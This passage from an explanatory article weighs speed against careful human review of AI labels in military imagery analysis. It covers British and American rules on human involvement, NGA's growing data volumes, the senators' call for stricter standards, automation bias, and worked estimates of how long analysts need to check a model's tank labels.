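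Britain's rules are somewhat broader. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American wording. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added a directive, JSP 936, which covers AI across defence, including systems that are not weapons, and so applies to a tool that describes images for analysts. It makes named senior officers responsible for their organisations' compliance. The directive's wider scope doesn't show that British analysts catch more errors, and neither country's rules on human involvement specify what the person must look at or for how long.

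### Faster approval and slower review

The first argument for speed is the amount of material. NGA expects that the volume of geospatial data could triple within five to ten years, and it cannot triple the number of analysts. Leaving images unopened also causes errors, because any tanks in them go unreported. According to SpaceNews, NGA deputy director Brett Markham wants AI to bring information to analysts in minutes instead of hours.

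Supporters of faster approval can also point out that delay keeps an old model in use, even if its replacement would make half as many mistakes. Officials say the United States must not fall behind China, according to CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in his January 2026 AI strategy to remove bureaucratic barriers. SpaceWatch.Global reports that NGA has set up a Rapid Capabilities Office to cut purchasing times from years to weeks.

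The three senators reply that agencies have put the speed of adoption ahead of governance. They want professional standards strict enough to keep AI-generated errors out of any intelligence that agencies circulate, particularly when it might lead to action against a nuclear-armed country. A source quoted by Ornedo said more bluntly that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Human analysts have never kept out every error, so the senators have a stronger case when they argue more narrowly that agencies should check more carefully when the consequences are greater.

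Part of this disagreement comes from using "speed" to mean several different things. An agency can buy a model in weeks and still test it well if it already has suitable images and available staff. A model that finds possible tanks quickly can also leave analysts more time to review each one. On the road with 1,000 vehicles, an analyst who spends a minute on each would need nearly 17 hours. Spending five minutes on each of the model's 67 "tank" labels would take about five and a half hours, but the analyst would never look at the two tanks the model missed.

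The gain disappears if managers use the saved time to demand more reports. An analyst checking 67 labels in half an hour has 27 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open the image, look for a gun barrel and consider whether the vehicle is a howitzer. The experiments on automation bias suggest that analysts would then approve many wrong labels, and readers would trust those labels more than if they had come from the model alone.

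The acceptable delay depends on what is in the picture. A cargo ship travels perhaps 15 nautical miles in an hour, so spending another hour on the manifest would have done the US military little harm. A mobile missile launcher, however, may drive away within minutes. A commander who expects to face such a target needs to decide beforehand which checks may be shortened and test how many errors get through when they are.
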